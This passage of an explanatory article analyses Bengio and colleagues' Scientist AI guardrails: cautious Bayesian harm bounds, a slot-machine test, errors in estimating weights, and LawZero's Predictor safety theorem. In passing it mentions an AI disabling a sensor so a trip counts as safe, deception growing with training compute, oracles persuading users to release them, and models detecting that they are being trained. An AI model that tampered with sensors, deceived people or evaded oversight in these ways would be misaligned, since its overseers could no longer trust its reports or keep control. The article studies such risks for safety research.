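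The paper compares the theories to a committee in which one unknown member is right. The committee's highest estimate of harm is then a safe upper limit, but a single far-fetched theory could push that limit high enough to rule everything out. Multiplying each theory's estimate by its weight reduces the influence of implausible theories.

More evidence can lift the veto. The rule selects B until A's weight is more than 50 times B's, because B's predicted harm is 50 times A's. Each stop shorter than 32 m doubles the ratio of A's weight to B's, and each longer one lowers it by a quarter. If the brakes are sound, the rule typically selects A and allows the trip after about 17 more stops.

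### What the theorem assumes

Bengio and colleagues prove that, after enough observations, the true probability of harm is no higher than the one the cautious rule returns. The theorem requires all of the following:

- The observations are independent and all come from the distribution given by the true theory.
- The theories are finite in number or can at least be listed one after another, and no two of them give the same distribution of observations.
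- The true theory is among them and has a prior above zero.
- The weights are the exact results of Bayes' rule.

The theorem doesn't specify how many observations are enough. Suppose that in a third theory, with a weight of 0.001, the brakes are about to fail completely and the chance of a collision is 0.9. The product is 0.0009, so the rule still selects B and returns 0.5, even if the third theory is true. As data accumulates, nearly all the weight moves to the true theory and the ordinary average becomes accurate too, so the guarantee starts to apply when there is less need for caution.

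If the true theory is missing, the weight moves to the theories that best fit the observed data, but those theories may still be wrong about harm. Similarly, the game programs in Aguilar Martín's experiments matched every sampled move but lacked the rule that decided close games.

The assumption of independent observations is also unrealistic for a system that acts, because its earlier results influence what it does and sees next. A second theorem drops this assumption. It ranks the theories by weight and keeps each one that has at least a share α of the combined weight of itself and all those ranked above it. With α at 0.1 or less, both A and B stay in the group. If

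α < δ × prior of the true theory,

then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is in the group at every moment, so the group's highest prediction of harm is a valid upper limit. This holds from the first observation, but nobody knows the prior of a theory that nobody has identified. If the true theory takes 10 bits to write down and δ is 5%, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000. If it takes 30 bits, α has to be below about 1 in 21 billion, and theories with almost no weight can block an action.

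Some theories agree on all the data, however much there is. For example, one theory might define harm as a collision, and another as the sensor recording a collision. They make the same predictions as long as the sensor works, so the data can't show which one matches what people mean by harm. An AI that followed the second theory could disable the sensor and count the trip as safe. With a small enough α, the group probably contains both theories until the sensor first fails. If the first theory also counts tampering with the sensor as harm, the AI could try to avoid tampering.

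### A slot machine that can explode

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. Each lever has some of ten possible features, and a hidden list contains the features that count toward the payout. A lever's average payout is the number of its features on that list, and random noise is added to each payout. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and updates their probabilities after every pull. If a payout exceeds a set limit, the machine explodes and the game ends, so the best-paying levers are also the most dangerous. A game has at most 25 pulls.

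Each guardrail blocks a lever if its estimate of the chance of an explosion exceeds a threshold C. The table summarises 10,000 games at different thresholds.

| Guardrail | Basis of the estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True list | The hidden list, which a real guardrail would not have | Almost no explosions at low C, many at C = 0.1 |
| Average | All lists, by weight | No explosions at low C, frequent ones at higher C |
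| Cautious rule | The list with the highest weight × harm | Few explosions, but low payouts |
| Group, α near 0 | The most pessimistic list in a large group | Few explosions, but almost every lever blocked |
| Group, α near 1 | The most pessimistic list in a very small group | Few levers blocked, frequent explosions |

Even the true list gave poor protection at C = 0.1, because 25 pulls that each carry a 10% risk lead to an explosion 93% of the time. With middling values of α, the group rule did slightly better than the average in some cases and slightly worse in others. The experiment therefore gives no clear reason to prefer either cautious rule to a plain average with a low threshold.

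How often a bound holds can also be misleading. With a large α, the group rule overestimated the risk of most levers, as an upper limit should. But it usually underestimated the risk of levers whose true risk was 50%, and its overestimates were for safer levers.

The test favoured the method in two ways. The true list was always among the 1,024 candidates, and a computer can calculate 1,024 weights exactly. Neither would be true of a Scientist AI that had to explain biology or human behaviour.

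### When the network gets the weights wrong

When data is scarce, several theories keep substantial Bayesian weight and the average reflects that uncertainty, so scarcity alone doesn't make the weights misleading. But Scientist AI would use a neural network's estimate of the weights, which may be wrong in situations unlike those in the network's training.

In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues reply that more computation brings the estimate closer to the true weights. The training objective has a single best solution, the exact answer from Bayes' rule. The network can create unlimited training examples by generating theories and comparing its estimates with the product of prior and likelihood. In current AI systems, by contrast, they see more deception as training uses more computation.

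This reply is sound but limited, because the estimate approaches the correct weights for the available data, not the truth about the world. If the data contain no sign of a leak, more computation won't reveal one. The convergence result also holds only in the limit, and Bengio and colleagues don't estimate how much computation would be enough. A question that contradicts itself has no unique solution, because Bayes' rule then divides zero by zero and any answer fits. They would have the system refuse such questions.

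They also describe one way training can fail before it reaches the limit. The network learns how plausible a theory is only by trying it, so it may never try the best one. If the search misses theory B, theory A gets all the weight, and both the average and the cautious rule return 0.01. They propose including every theory that human scientists have suggested, which at least keeps known theories from being missed. Confidence intervals can allow for small errors in the weights of theories the network has found, but they offer little protection against one it has missed.

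The network is also likely to underestimate how well a theory fits the data if the theory takes a lot of computing to apply, and so to give it too little weight. Bengio and colleagues regard this partly as a strength, because it explains why a chemist uses chemical rules instead of solving the equations of quantum physics for every molecule. But it could weaken a safety check if the mechanism behind a rare accident takes a lot of computing to simulate.

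By early 2025, researchers had used these training methods only on short theories in narrow fields, with networks much smaller than the leading AI models. Language models don't seem to weigh theories reliably on their own. In *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026), an agent that planned its own research spent 83% of its steps on tests and none on updating its stated beliefs. With a protocol that kept a separate record of its beliefs, it revised them after 78% of the steps that produced evidence. A revised belief can still have the wrong probability. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) proposes measuring such errors by comparing language models' probabilities with exact Bayesian answers.

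### Reading a million theories

Bengio and colleagues expect each theory to be readable, because the prior favours short theories in which each event has few direct causes. But a person would need more than eight working years to read a million theories at one minute each. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the inference machine's answers will often be harder to explain than the theories, much as a physicist can't put into words how she judges the flow of water. They propose letting users ask for an explanation and then question any part of it in more detail.

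Under the cautious rule, a blocked action is easier to audit than an approved one, because the block can be traced to one theory. A warehouse manager who learns that the rule stopped the cart because of a possible leak can inspect the brakes. An approval depends on the predictions and weights of all the theories the network considered, and on the network not having missed a dangerous one.

A large number of theories can even make the cautious rule less cautious than the average. Suppose theory B is split into 1,000 versions, each with the leak in a slightly different place. Each version has a weight of 0.0001 and predicts a certain collision, while A still has a weight of 0.9 and predicts 0.01. The average is 0.109. But the product of weight and prediction is 0.0001 for each version and 0.009 for A, so the rule selects A and returns 0.01. The rule's output can therefore depend on how finely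 the theories divide the possibilities. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only after enough data.

The first open problem in the 2024 paper is that the rule may be too cautious. Bengio and colleagues give no limit on how much it may overestimate harm, and some simple theories that fit all the data may treat harmless actions as harmful. They suggest that a human mentor could demonstrate safe actions. These demonstrations would help with routine tasks, but less with the new experiments researchers might want a Scientist AI for.

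### Answers that affect the world

An AI that only answers questions can still change events. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) points out that even a perfectly confined system might persuade its users to release it. One solution the paper proposes is to let the system choose only from a short list of harmless answers, which would rule out most of Scientist AI's intended uses. A prediction can also help cause the event it predicts. If a trusted forecaster announces that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and cause the failure.

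Bengio and colleagues propose asking the system what would happen if nobody saw its answer, and training it only on a fixed set of data. They also argue that theories with hidden goals would get little weight, because the hidden instructions make them longer. Ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less plausible before its predictions are taken into account. This argument assumes that the instructions don't improve the predictions enough to make up for the extra length.

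In June 2025, Bengio announced LawZero, a non-profit he founded to develop the idea (Time, *The Most-Cited Computer Scientist Plans to Make AI More Trustworthy*). The main theoretical result so far is a safety argument in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). The paper's design differs somewhat from the 2025 version. A network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, either directly or by averaging over intermediate statements that a second component, the Explainer, proposes. Only the second method gives explicit reasons for the answer.

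Before training, software would label most text as claims that somebody made. A flat-earth website, for example, would count as evidence that someone made certain claims, and the Predictor would have to estimate separately whether they are true. This should teach the Predictor to explain human statements instead of imitating them. Training also must not reward the Predictor for anything that happens as a result of its answers.

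The central theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

probability of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous networks at any level of training error, before training favours some networks over others. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous network would be at most one in a million. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because a major disaster would require the Predictor to rate many dangerous steps as safe in a coordinated way. They expect C to be small because training never rewards such a pattern.

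Both arguments are plausible, but neither gives a measured value. Errors in one network are seldom independent, and a single false belief about a chemical could make 20 dangerous steps look safe. The theorem also defines danger using the exact Bayesian probabilities, so it doesn't cover hazards that the data don't reveal. The separate argument for accuracy again assumes that the models considered include at least one correct causal model. The authors defend this assumption by allowing theories of any length in ordinary language, mathematics or code, which makes the set more likely to contain a correct theory but harder to search.

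LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents that use the Predictor. LawZero has proposed experiments to test the assumptions. The paper specifies what the labelling software must do but doesn't provide a finished algorithm. The full design also requires training a Predictor from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model.

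LawZero's research page lists no trained Scientist AI. It lists an experiment in which researchers disturbed one sentence by altering the internal numbers of existing language models. The models could detect which sentence it was, often with perfect accuracy. The researchers discuss whether a model could use such signals to recognise that it is being trained.

TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* reports that LawZero had $30 million in initial funding. Bengio planned to demonstrate the method first and then ask donors, governments or AI companies to pay for a version as large as the leading models, because he thinks a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it monitors. In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, and LawZero (2026) intends to use them to train and evaluate the main components at a larger scale.
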